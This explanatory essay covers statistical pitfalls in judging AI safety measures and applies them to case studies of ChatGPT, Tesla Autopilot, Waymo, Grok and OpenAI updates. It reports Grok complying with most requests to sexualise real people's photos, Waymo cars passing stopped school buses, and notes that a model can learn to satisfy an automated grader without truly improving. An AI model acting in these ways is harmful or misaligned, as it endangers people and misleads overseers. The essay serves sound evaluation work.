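Following the three regions over time would remove the effect of lasting differences between them, such as better schools. It would not separate the effect of the safeguard from that of region 3's lessons if the lessons started in the same month that parents began turning the safeguard on. This confounding over time can mislead even an analyst who has a complete record for every user. The ecological fallacy, by contrast, comes from having totals that don't link each user's safeguard to that user's incidents.

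### A change in who uses the service

Group averages can also change because the people in the group change. If a company adds a filter for everyone just as its service becomes popular with teenagers, the average incident rate could change even if no individual user's rate does.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' incidents per million sessions | 2 | 1.5 |
| Teenagers' incidents per million sessions | 20 | 15 |
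| Teenagers' share of sessions | 10% | 30% |
| All users' incidents per million sessions | 3.8 | 5.55 |

The rate fell by 25% for both adults and teenagers, yet the overall rate rose by 46%. The overall rate was 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 before the filter and 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 15 = 5.55 afterwards. Teenagers have ten times the adults' rate, so the rise in their share of sessions from 10% to 30% outweighed the improvement in both groups.

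This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives simplified figures for a better-known example, graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women have a higher acceptance rate than men in both faculties (97% against 91%, and 33% against 20%) but a lower rate overall (78% against 84%), because a larger share of them applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants. Unlike the ecological fallacy, in which the analyst lacks figures for individuals, Simpson's paradox can arise even with complete data, and the analyst still has to decide whether to believe the combined figures or the separate ones.

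If the filter had nothing to do with the arrival of the teenagers, the separate figures are the right ones, and the company can combine them again with a fixed mix of users. With the old mix, the later rate would have been

0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.85,

which is 0.95 below the original 3.8. With the new mix, the rate without the filter would have been

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4,

and the actual 5.55 is 1.85 below it. Both comparisons give a reduction of 25%, but the number of incidents prevented per million sessions is nearly twice as large with the new mix. (If the percentage reduction differed between adults and teenagers, the overall percentage would depend on the mix too.) The new mix is the natural choice for asking what the filter did for the people who used the service while it was in place. It also splits the overall rise of 1.75 into a rise of 3.6 from the change of users and a fall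 of 1.85 from the filter.

A comparison service solves the problem only if its users changed in the same way. If it had the same rates, gained the same share of teenagers and had no filter, its rate would rise from 3.8 to 7.4, and difference-in-differences would give the correct estimate, 1.75 − 3.6 = −1.85. If its mix of users and their rates stayed the same, the estimate would be +1.75, and the filter would look harmful.

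Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, point out that when each period has a different sample of people, many widely used methods assume that the mix of people stays the same. They mention a study of how Napster, the early file-sharing service, affected music sales. The first households to go online were younger, richer and better educated than those that followed. Later internet users would have spent less on music anyway, so an analyst who ignored the change could attribute too much of the decline in sales to Napster. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) similarly concludes that adjusting for people's characteristics in the usual ways generally leaves a bias when the mix changes.

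Sant'Anna and Xu assume parallel trends within each type of user instead of for the service as a whole. Suppose the teenage rate on the comparison service fell from 18 to 16 and its adult rate didn't change. The counterfactual for teenagers on the treated service is then 20 − 2 = 18, which makes the effect on them 15 − 18 = −3. The effect on adults is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Weighted by the treated service's later mix, the effect is

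0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −1.25.

When the mix of users really was constant, this approach is less precise than one that assumes a constant mix, because it can't pool information about users across periods. Sant'Anna and Xu therefore propose testing whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. When they reanalysed a study of how lower tariffs between South Africa and Mozambique affected bribery, they found no sign that a changing mix had distorted the result. Passing this test has the same weakness as passing a test of earlier trends.

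### When the separate figures mislead

The company should be more careful if the filter itself changed the mix of users. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, states an intuitive theorem: an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must also make it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. In the example, the filter lowered the rate in both age groups, but if it also drove adults away, it changed the groups' relative sizes and the theorem doesn't apply.

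The overall rate isn't a reliable guide either, because it doesn't show how many sessions there were. Suppose the service began with 9 million adult sessions and 1 million teenage ones, which produced 38 incidents. If the filter annoyed adults so much that their sessions dropped to 2.3 million, teenagers would account for 30% of sessions and there would be about 18 incidents. If teenage sessions grew to 3.9 million instead, teenagers would account for the same share, but there would be about 72 incidents. The overall rate would be about 5.6 incidents per million sessions in both cases.

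Splitting the figures can do worse than the combined total when the measure changes which subgroup a person appears in. Suppose the filter is stricter for accounts registered to teenagers, and some of them register again as adults. They account for half of the 1 million teenage sessions and 5 of the 20 teenage incidents. If the filter prevents nothing, the figures become:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
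| Registered adults | 18 incidents in 9 million sessions (2.0 per million) | 23 in 9.5 million (2.4 per million) |
| Registered teenagers | 20 incidents in 1 million sessions (20 per million) | 15 in 0.5 million (30 per million) |
| Everyone | 38 incidents in 10 million sessions (3.8 per million) | 38 in 10 million (3.8 per million) |

The rate rises in both groups even though there are no extra incidents. Reweighting to the old mix would give about 5.2 per million and wrongly suggest that the filter had done serious harm. The combined rate of 3.8 correctly shows that nothing changed. For people who already had an account, using their age group from before the filter would avoid this error.

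As Arah (2008) explains in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, choosing which table to believe requires background knowledge about what causes what, which an analyst can't get from the numbers alone. Here the company would need to know whether teenagers had been changing their registered ages.

### Who did the safeguard protect?

Even an unbiased estimate for a group doesn't show which of its members benefited. Suppose a company offers the optional safeguard in regions picked by lottery. Half of the users there turn it on, and the offer lowers the incident rate from 10 to 8 per million sessions. Because the regions were picked by lottery, the drop of 2 per million is an unbiased estimate of the offer's effect on those regions.

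The group trend doesn't show whether the users who turned the safeguard on were safer for it. By the identity above, half of their rate plus half of everyone else's rate equals 8, so their rate could be anywhere from 0 to 16. If the safeguard blocks harmful advice, the users who turned it on probably benefited. If it stops people from making fake nude images of their classmates, the benefit goes to the classmates, who may not have turned anything on. News of the offer might also have made every user in those regions more cautious.

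If an analyst can rule out such spillovers, so that the offer affected only the half who turned the safeguard on, the average effect on that half must be −2 ÷ 0.5 = −4 per million sessions. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, which uses something outside people's control (the offer) to estimate the effect of something they choose (the safeguard). Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, set out when a group-level variable can play this role. It must influence what individuals do, share no unmeasured causes with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through those actions. It also must not push some people in the opposite direction from the rest, as smog would if some people stayed indoors so much on bad days that they breathed less of it.

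They use this reasoning to argue that, contrary to common belief, individual data are not always better than group data. A company with a record for every user could compare those who turned the safeguard on with those who didn't. That comparison might be worse than the regional one, because careful people are more likely to turn on a safeguard and less likely to get into trouble anyway. The same problem arises when comparing cyclists who choose to wear helmets with those who don't. A law that makes helmets compulsory raises helmet use among both careful and careless cyclists, so it looks like a good instrument for estimating the effect of helmets.

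In Australia, head injuries among cyclists fell after helmet laws were introduced, but they followed much the same downward trend among pedestrians, who had no new helmets. The researcher who compared the two groups (another Robinson) credited other road-safety measures, such as speed enforcement and drink-driving laws. Surveys also found that the helmet laws had discouraged children from cycling. In two of them, the drop in the number of child cyclists was 15 times and 2.2 times as large as the rise in the number wearing helmets. Less cycling can also reduce injuries, so the change in injuries after a helmet law can't show how well a helmet protects a head.

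A government deciding whether to keep the helmet law may need to know exactly this, the effect of the whole policy on injuries and on cycling. Loney and Nagelkerke make the same point about a city-centre congestion charge, where studying whole populations is the natural way to find out whether fewer children see a doctor with breathing problems. Some benefits hardly exist at the level of one person. A vaccine protects people who never had it by making infection rarer around them, and comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated neighbours would miss that. A regulator deciding whether to require a safeguard on every chat service should want to count the classmates too. The group studied then has to be wide enough to include any harm that moves elsewhere, as car theft may have done in Buenos Aires.

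Group and individual evidence sometimes agree. Idrovo (2011), in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, cites thyroid cancer in Ukraine, which studies of areas, of patients and of people followed over time all linked to radioactive iodine exposure. He objects to presuming a fallacy whenever a study uses group data. Schwartz (1994), in *The fallacy of the ecological fallacy*, argues that the underlying problems are questions of validity that are not unique to studies of groups. That seems right about confounding, though researchers with individual records don't have to guess who was exposed.

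### One average, many patterns of effect

The average effect of a safeguard on the people who had it doesn't show how the effect varied among them. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) contains eight graphs of individual effects, each with an average of 0.1. In one, everyone gains exactly 0.1. In another, the effect is large for a few people and zero for the rest, and in a third it varies so widely that many people are worse off. In four of the graphs, the effect varies with a characteristic people had beforehand. For example, a training course might help only people with enough preparation, and a medical treatment might do nothing for the healthiest patients, who don't need it, or for the sickest, who get it too late.

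Their clearest example is a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 might live either way, 450 might die either way, and 250 might survive only because of the drug. Survival would rise by the same amount if the drug saved 350 patients and killed 100. The fall in the teenagers' rate from 20 to 15 incidents per million sessions is ambiguous in the same way. The filter may have prevented 5 incidents per million sessions and caused none, or it may have prevented 8 and caused 3, for example by refusing to tell someone how to treat an overdose.

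A trial can't separate these possibilities directly, because researchers never see the same person both with and without the treatment. They can compare types of people, and if the filter increased incidents among users who asked about emergencies, that would be a strong hint. But by Gelman and colleagues' rule of thumb, detecting a difference between two subgroups' effects takes 16 times the sample needed to detect the average effect. The rule assumes that the difference is half as large as the average effect. The difference between the effects in two halves of a sample also has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so the analyst needs four times the precision and therefore 16 times the data. Safety teams with a few dozen incidents don't have enough data for this comparison.

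When a measure affects users differently, its average effect also depends on which users a service has, so a filter that worked well on a service for teenagers may do little on one for accountants. If the company knows the effect for each type of user, it can reweight those effects to match the new service's mix of users, as in the example above. This adjusts only for the characteristics the company measured, and the effects may also differ for other reasons.

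### Donated ChatGPT conversations about health

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, October 2026) drew on a history for each user, which most outside researchers lack. It studied 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had donated their complete ChatGPT records. These contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health. A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored each of ChatGPT's replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), and a conversation counted as high-risk if its lowest score was 3 or less. Between 20.6% and 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

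Each record shows which version of ChatGPT answered. The table gives the high-risk share for the oldest main version and the two newest in the data.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The share rose with each model up to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although GPT-4o and GPT-5, which came in between, had nearly the same share. The figures for GPT-5.2 are the least stable because they come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

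A change in the mix of users or questions could entirely explain a group trend like this. People who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 may have differed from those who came later, and they may have asked it different things. The share of conversations that were high-risk varied by subject, from 8% to 12% for requests for general health information to 40% to 48% for questions about a specific condition and its care. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore adjusted for subject and country, and the order of the versions stayed the same.

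They also looked at 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health. Among these people's conversations, 19.0% of those with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8% of those with GPT-5.1. New users can't have caused that rise, because the same people used both models.

Other changes in the mix could still have raised the high-risk share. The two percentages appear to pool all 240 people's conversations, and a pooled share can rise even if no individual user's share does. Suppose some users have a high-risk share of 10% with either version and the rest have 40% with either. If the second group's conversations grew from 30% to 59% of the total, the pooled share would rise from 19% to about 28%. Calculating the change for each user and then averaging would rule this out.

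The same person may also ask about more serious matters later on, after a diagnosis for example. And because one bad reply is enough to make a conversation high-risk, longer conversations are more likely to qualify. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of scoring 3 or less, a conversation with four replies would be high-risk 19% of the time and one with six replies 26% of the time, even though no single reply had become more dangerous. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest longer conversations as one possible cause of the trend, along with newer models refusing less often. A user who gets more replies does run more risk, but a count of high-risk replies per thousand would show whether the advice itself had got worse. (The choice of denominator matters here as much as it does for incident reports.)

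Roy Chowdhury and Garimella caution that they can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of time, since newer versions answered later conversations. They claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded, not that any release is unsafe by design. That claim is fair, except for GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. It is limited to this group of paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site and to risk as one AI model scored it, and nobody observed what happened to the users' health.

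Averages can also hide what individual histories show. About one conversation in five was high-risk, but between 52% and 62% of the users with health conversations had at least one high-risk conversation. The researchers could give the scoring model a summary of what the user had told ChatGPT earlier for 5,657 conversations. With the summary, the model rated 26% of the conversations that had looked low-risk as high-risk. In one of these, ChatGPT had recommended heavy lifting and core exercises, which is ordinary advice for most people, to someone who had had surgery on the small intestine.

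Part of that increase may come from the instructions, which allowed the scoring model to take off a point for especially vulnerable users. But its separate ratings of the likelihood and severity of harm also got worse, even though the instructions for those hadn't changed. Fitness advice moved from among the safest subjects to among the riskiest. So a filter tested on replies without the user's history could lower the measured rate and still miss the people for whom ordinary advice is dangerous.

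## What have before-and-after comparisons shown about AI products in use?

The donated ChatGPT conversations came from the same users before and after ordinary model upgrades. In the cases below, a company changed its product on a publicly known date to prevent a particular harm. The changes were mostly software that reached nearly everyone within weeks, which is good for safety but leaves few users for a comparison group.

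### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. On 12 December 2023, after a long investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not stop drivers from misusing it. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that introduced stricter checks on the driver's attention, larger warnings and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. It also offered a setting that makes it more obvious when automatic steering has switched off.

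On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes among its reasons, all in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip on a slippery road, and in five the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

Many people took the 20 crashes as proof that the recall had failed. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". But the same number can also make the recall look very successful. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 216 crashes of the same three types between August 2022 and August 2023, or about 17 a month. In the four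 and a half months after the recall, there were between 4 and 5 a month, an apparent fall of about three quarters.

That comparison is no better than the first. The later count, which NHTSA called preliminary, leaves out cars that had not yet installed the update. Tesla had also released another update, outside the recall, to reduce crashes on wet roads, so some of any improvement may have come from that update.

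Above all, neither count comes with the number of miles driven. Suppose that cars with the update had driven 200 million miles on Autopilot by April. Their 20 crashes would then equal 0.10 per million miles, which is half the earlier rate if that rate was 0.20 but double if it was 0.05. Chance adds further doubt, since a count of 20 is compatible with an expected number from about 12 to 31.

The crash count is uncertain too. Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or similar device fires, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. If the share of crashes Tesla misses stayed constant, the undercount would cancel out of a before-and-after ratio. But if the update made severe crashes milder, some of them would drop out of Tesla's count, and the update would seem better at preventing crashes than it was.

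NHTSA didn't need a crash rate to justify its review, though. It was asking whether the defect remained, and a few avoidable crashes in updated cars are a good reason to ask. Its laboratory tests are better evidence on that question than the 20 crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that with the cabin camera covered, testers could find no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. If the update doesn't change the timing of warnings in those conditions, that part of the remedy can't prevent crashes in them. The tests don't show how much the suspensions and the other changes achieved.

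### Could the update dates rescue the comparison?

Tesla's cars didn't all install the update on the same day. In principle, that allows the kind of staged comparison that Callaway and Sant'Anna developed, which would group cars by the week they installed the update and compare each group with cars that didn't have it yet. Winter weather and holiday traffic would affect both and largely cancel out.

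NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the data this requires. Its letter of 6 May 2024 requested the dates when Tesla sent the update to each car and when the car installed it. It also requested mileage with and without Autopilot in use, monthly from January 2021 up to the recall and weekly afterwards. Tesla had to split the later Autopilot miles by whether the car had the update, and state for every crash whether the car had it at the time.

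Owners choose when to install an update, so the date Tesla sent it matters as well as the date it was installed. Owners who install it immediately may be more careful drivers or heavier users of Autopilot. Tesla chose when to send it, so grouping the cars by that date avoids bias from the owners' choice, provided that Tesla didn't send it first to the cars it was most worried about.

The request, however, covers mileage by model, model year and hardware version, but not weekly mileage for each car. An analyst could compare crash rates for updated and waiting cars in the same week, which is a comparison of levels. Calculating each installation group's earlier crash rate would require that group's mileage before the recall. The requested totals would provide this only if Tesla had released the update to some models or hardware versions before others.

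Most of the waiting cars also got the update quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 1,821,966 vehicles, or 90%, by its first quarterly report, and 98.8% by the end of 2025. The cars still without the update after two years are probably unusual ones that sit in garages or rarely connect to the internet. The comparison is therefore useful only for the first few weeks, which would include few crashes. At the earlier pace of 17 a month, there would be about 24 in six weeks. If both groups drove equally far and the update had no effect, we would expect about 12 crashes in each. The difference would be statistically significant if the updated cars had about 3 crashes and the others had 12, a reduction of 75%.

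Counting a more common event would help, but the obvious candidate, warnings that tell drivers to put their hands on the wheel, doesn't work. NHTSA asked for weekly counts of these warnings. The recall changed the rules for issuing them, so the count could rise even as drivers became more attentive.

The suspensions can also change exposure by shifting miles from Autopilot to manual control, since a driver who loses Autopilot for a week still drives. Crashes per Autopilot mile might then fall because the least attentive drivers were no longer using it, even if they crashed just as often when driving manually. NHTSA requested manual mileage, but it asked only for crashes in which Autopilot was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, so the data would not have shown whether crashes had shifted to manual driving.

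Outsiders can't do any of these calculations, so they can't tell from public evidence whether the recall reduced crashes. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its entire first response, so no public version exists. The review appears to be still open more than two and a half years after it began. NHTSA did close a Tesla investigation in July 2026, but that was a separate one into unexpected braking, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

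### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without drivers. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin, and the company changed its software. The public record of this case is much better than that of the Tesla case, because the school district has cameras on its buses.

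NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own account. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other vehicles will do. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on when their software classified them as blocking it. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and reported the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, dated 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

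The district's figures cover more than this one fault. The table puts its record beside the software changes.

| Period | Software | Recorded in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | Fault widespread from mid-September; fix arriving from 5 November | 19 violations |
| 17 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Fix on every car | 4 or 5 violations |
| After March 2026, up to November | Later versions | No citations, according to Waymo |

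The first row comes from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. For the second row, School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) gives 23.

Five of the first 19 violations belong in neither the "before" nor the "after" period. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the district's lawyers complained that these five came after Waymo had assured them on 5 November that updates were in place. The district had good reason to be angry about that, but Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so the cars involved may not have had the fix yet.

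The first clear evidence that the finished fix hadn't ended the violations came on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. It is harder to tell whether the fix made violations rarer. The district counted about 1.5 a week up to mid-November and five in the eight weeks to mid-January, which would be 0.6 a week. But if school closures for Thanksgiving and Christmas took up three of those eight weeks, the rate was 1 per school week, about a third lower than before. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about 75% to a rise of nearly 80%.

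These figures also don't account for how many cars Waymo had in Austin or how often they encountered a school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the right denominator. Dividing incidents by that number would keep a growing fleet or a school holiday from distorting the comparison.

Changes in the share of violations recorded are less of a worry here than usual. The bus drivers had told the district nothing about Waymo. Officials found the violations by reviewing camera footage after a widely reported incident in Georgia, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras had been running since the first day of term, so the publicity couldn't inflate the later count relative to the earlier one, as it can with news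 reports.

### One fault or every violation?

The fix targeted one fault, but the district counted every illegal pass. Even if all 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault were in Austin, 7 of the first 19 violations would not be linked to it, and some of the 19 may date from before the faulty software was in wide use. Fixing the fault completely might therefore still have left a fair number of violations.

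NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes an incident on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped correctly, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The immediate cause was the assistant's mistake, which the November software may have been unable to prevent. An engineer checking whether the software fix worked could reasonably leave this incident out, but a parent, or a regulator deciding whether the cars are safe near schools, would want it included.

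In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new review of whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. This could be true even if the fix reduced the incident rate, because the fault was widespread for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost twelve months passed between then and the review. If there had been 15 incidents in the two months and 30 in the twelve, two thirds would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have dropped from 7.5 to 2.5.

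Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is roughly 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays. If Austin's cameras still caught every violation and Waymo's cars still met the city's school buses as often, 20 weeks without a citation would be very unlikely unless the true rate had fallen below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the autumn 2025 rate. This is much better evidence of improvement than the handful of violations in December and January. However, it points to a cause other than the November fix, since violations continued for months after it. Later software, better instructions for remote assistants or a change in where the cars drive could each explain the improvement. The last of these would reduce incidents by reducing exposure, as Cruise's suspension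 did.

Human drivers in Austin could serve as a comparison group because they meet the same buses under the same cameras. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025. If weekly citations of human drivers halved over the same period, perhaps because fewer buses were running, an analyst would expect Waymo's to halve even without a fix. The analyst would still need to adjust for the size of Waymo's fleet. There would also be a small spillover from Waymos to human drivers. On 12 January, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, including a car that had been waiting behind the Waymo and followed it through.

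### Waymo against human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This compares the cars' performance with that of human drivers but doesn't show whether the update changed it. The cars could have been better than human drivers both before and after the update, or worse both times, whatever effect the update had.

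The same distinction applies to Waymo's main safety figures, which are among the most detailed any AI company publishes. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
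| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police records and traffic data. Waymo's researchers counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis used, which excluded motorways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. They also adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this last adjustment, the human rate for injury crashes would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

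Differences between the groups matter less here than they did between Vienna's clinics, because the question is what happens when Waymo's system replaces the drivers now on the road, including the drunk and tired ones. The exact percentage calls for more caution, because Waymo's advantage varies between cities mostly because the human benchmark does. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's is 0.67 and 0.56. But a gap this large over 271 million miles is hard to attribute to chance or to the adjustments.

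None of this shows whether a particular software change made the cars safer, because the figures pool years of driving under many versions. They also couldn't have revealed the school-bus fault or its repair, since the fault caused no collisions. Tracking Waymo's overall crash rate by quarter wouldn't be enough to judge an update, because the company keeps expanding, and a new city with harder streets could raise the average, as the teenagers did on the chat service. Judging an update from these data would require crashes and miles broken down by software version, city and week.

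### Grok's image restrictions

Incidents involving Grok, the chatbot that xAI builds into the social network X, were frequent enough for a before-and-after comparison. After the update of late December 2025, users were publicly asking it to undress people in photographs. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation by Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. The separate Grok app has different restrictions.

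The estimates from before the restrictions are counts of public posts. Booth cites one of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted over eleven days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or roughly 11,000 an hour. Random error is tiny in a sample that large, so the gap between the two estimates must come mainly from differences in the hours covered and in what counted as sexualised.

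The best-known evidence from after the restrictions comes from Reuters. In the second half of January, nine of its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second, although its public account was no longer posting such images in anything like the earlier volume. The restrictions were therefore far from complete, but we can't work out from these results how much had changed, because nobody had put the same requests to Grok before 9 January and we can't subtract a success rate for chosen requests from a number of images per hour.

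A good before-and-after comparison of public posts on X would be easy. With thousands of images an hour, a drop within hours of a restriction would stand out from any slow decline as the fad wore off. An analyst would need to draw the same kind of random sample after each restriction and use the same definition throughout. The two restrictions came only five days apart, but hourly data could still separate their immediate effects. Unlike the second, the first restriction reduced the number of people who could ask and did not necessarily change what Grok did when a subscriber asked.

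The separate app is a poor comparison group for X because people who lost the feature on X could move to the app. Difference-in-differences would then count the images they made there as further evidence that the restriction worked, the mistake that Donohue and colleagues suspected in Buenos Aires. The app is more useful for detecting displacement. But its images are private unless someone shares them, so outsiders can't count them the way the deepfake forum study counted posts, and only xAI could say whether the total across X and the app fell.

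### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

Some developers publish their own before-and-after figures, using data that outsiders can't see. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on an update to ChatGPT's default model meant to improve its replies to people in distress. Clinicians helped define a good reply, and OpenAI then measured how often replies fell short of that standard, both in a test of difficult conversations and in live traffic.

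| Subject | Failing replies in the test, old model | Failing replies in the test, updated model | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

The test is the cleaner comparison of the two models. Both versions answered the same conversations, so changes in users or season cannot explain the difference. The test nearly avoids Holland's problem, because a developer can observe replies to the same message with and without the update. This works only for single replies, because in a real conversation the user responds to what the chatbot wrote, and after a few turns the conversations with the two versions would differ.

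OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so the 8% and 9% are a poor guide to how often ordinary users get a bad reply. The live figures cover ordinary users, but they compare one group with its own past. If people brought milder problems to ChatGPT in October than in the weeks before, the share of failing replies would have dropped without any update. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and the company published the live results as percentage reductions without the underlying rates. Still, the model changed on a known date, and a shift in users big enough to produce such large reductions within weeks seems unlikely.

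A harder problem is that OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and used automated graders to score the result. A model can learn to satisfy a grader without improving as much for the people who read its replies. OpenAI also had clinicians rate replies directly, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. This supports a real improvement, but GPT-4o is older than the model the update replaced, so the clinicians' percentages can't confirm those from the automated graders.

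And a failing reply is not yet a harm. The chain from one to the other has several links:

harms = conversations × share with a failing reply × chance that a failing reply leads to harm.

The update reduced the number of failing replies, but the report doesn't say what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The number of people harmed may have fallen by much less than 65% if most of the failing replies that the update removed were only clumsy, such as those that left out a helpline number, or by more if it removed the most dangerous ones first. The study of ChatGPT's health advice also lacked information about what happened to users afterwards, even with each person's complete history to draw on.

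## How could a developer or regulator set up a convincing comparison?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model for everyone, so it could compare live replies only with earlier ones. A developer that releases a safeguard one country at a time can set up a better comparison, but it has to make some decisions before the release begins.

A hypothetical company has a chatbot that sometimes encourages users to harm themselves. It has built a filter that checks each reply and blocks the dangerous ones. The chatbot runs in 24 countries, and the company will switch the filter on in four more of them at the start of each month, so all 24 will have it by the sixth month.

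### Before the first country gets the filter

The company starts by writing down its question: by what percentage does the filter reduce the rate of replies that encourage self-harm, among people who already use the service? It can answer this from its logs, but it can't use them to determine how many injuries the replies led to.

An incident is any reply that reaches a user and encourages self-harm or explains how to do it, whether or not an injury follows. Reading conversations at random would turn up very few. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so 10,000 random messages would include about five, and most of the replies to those would probably be harmless. To find likely incidents, the company needs a classifier separate from the filter. The filter blocks every reply it recognises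 as dangerous, so after the release it would find no incidents, however many it had missed.

The company instead runs the same version of a separate classifier over all the study's logs. Clinicians then check a sample of its decisions without knowing which country or month each log came from. They need a detailed written definition, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

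To measure exposure, the company lists every account active in the three months before the first release and assigns each to the country where its owner mostly used it. The incident rate is the number of incidents per million listed accounts per month. The filter can't change this list, though it could change the number of messages.

The company decides the release order by lottery. It sorts the countries into four sets of six with similar past incident rates, then draws an order within each set, so that one country from each set gets the filter every month. Without a lottery, the company might start where incidents were rising fastest. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021) point out in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* that random timing is a stronger condition than parallel trends, and one that a developer can guarantee by design.

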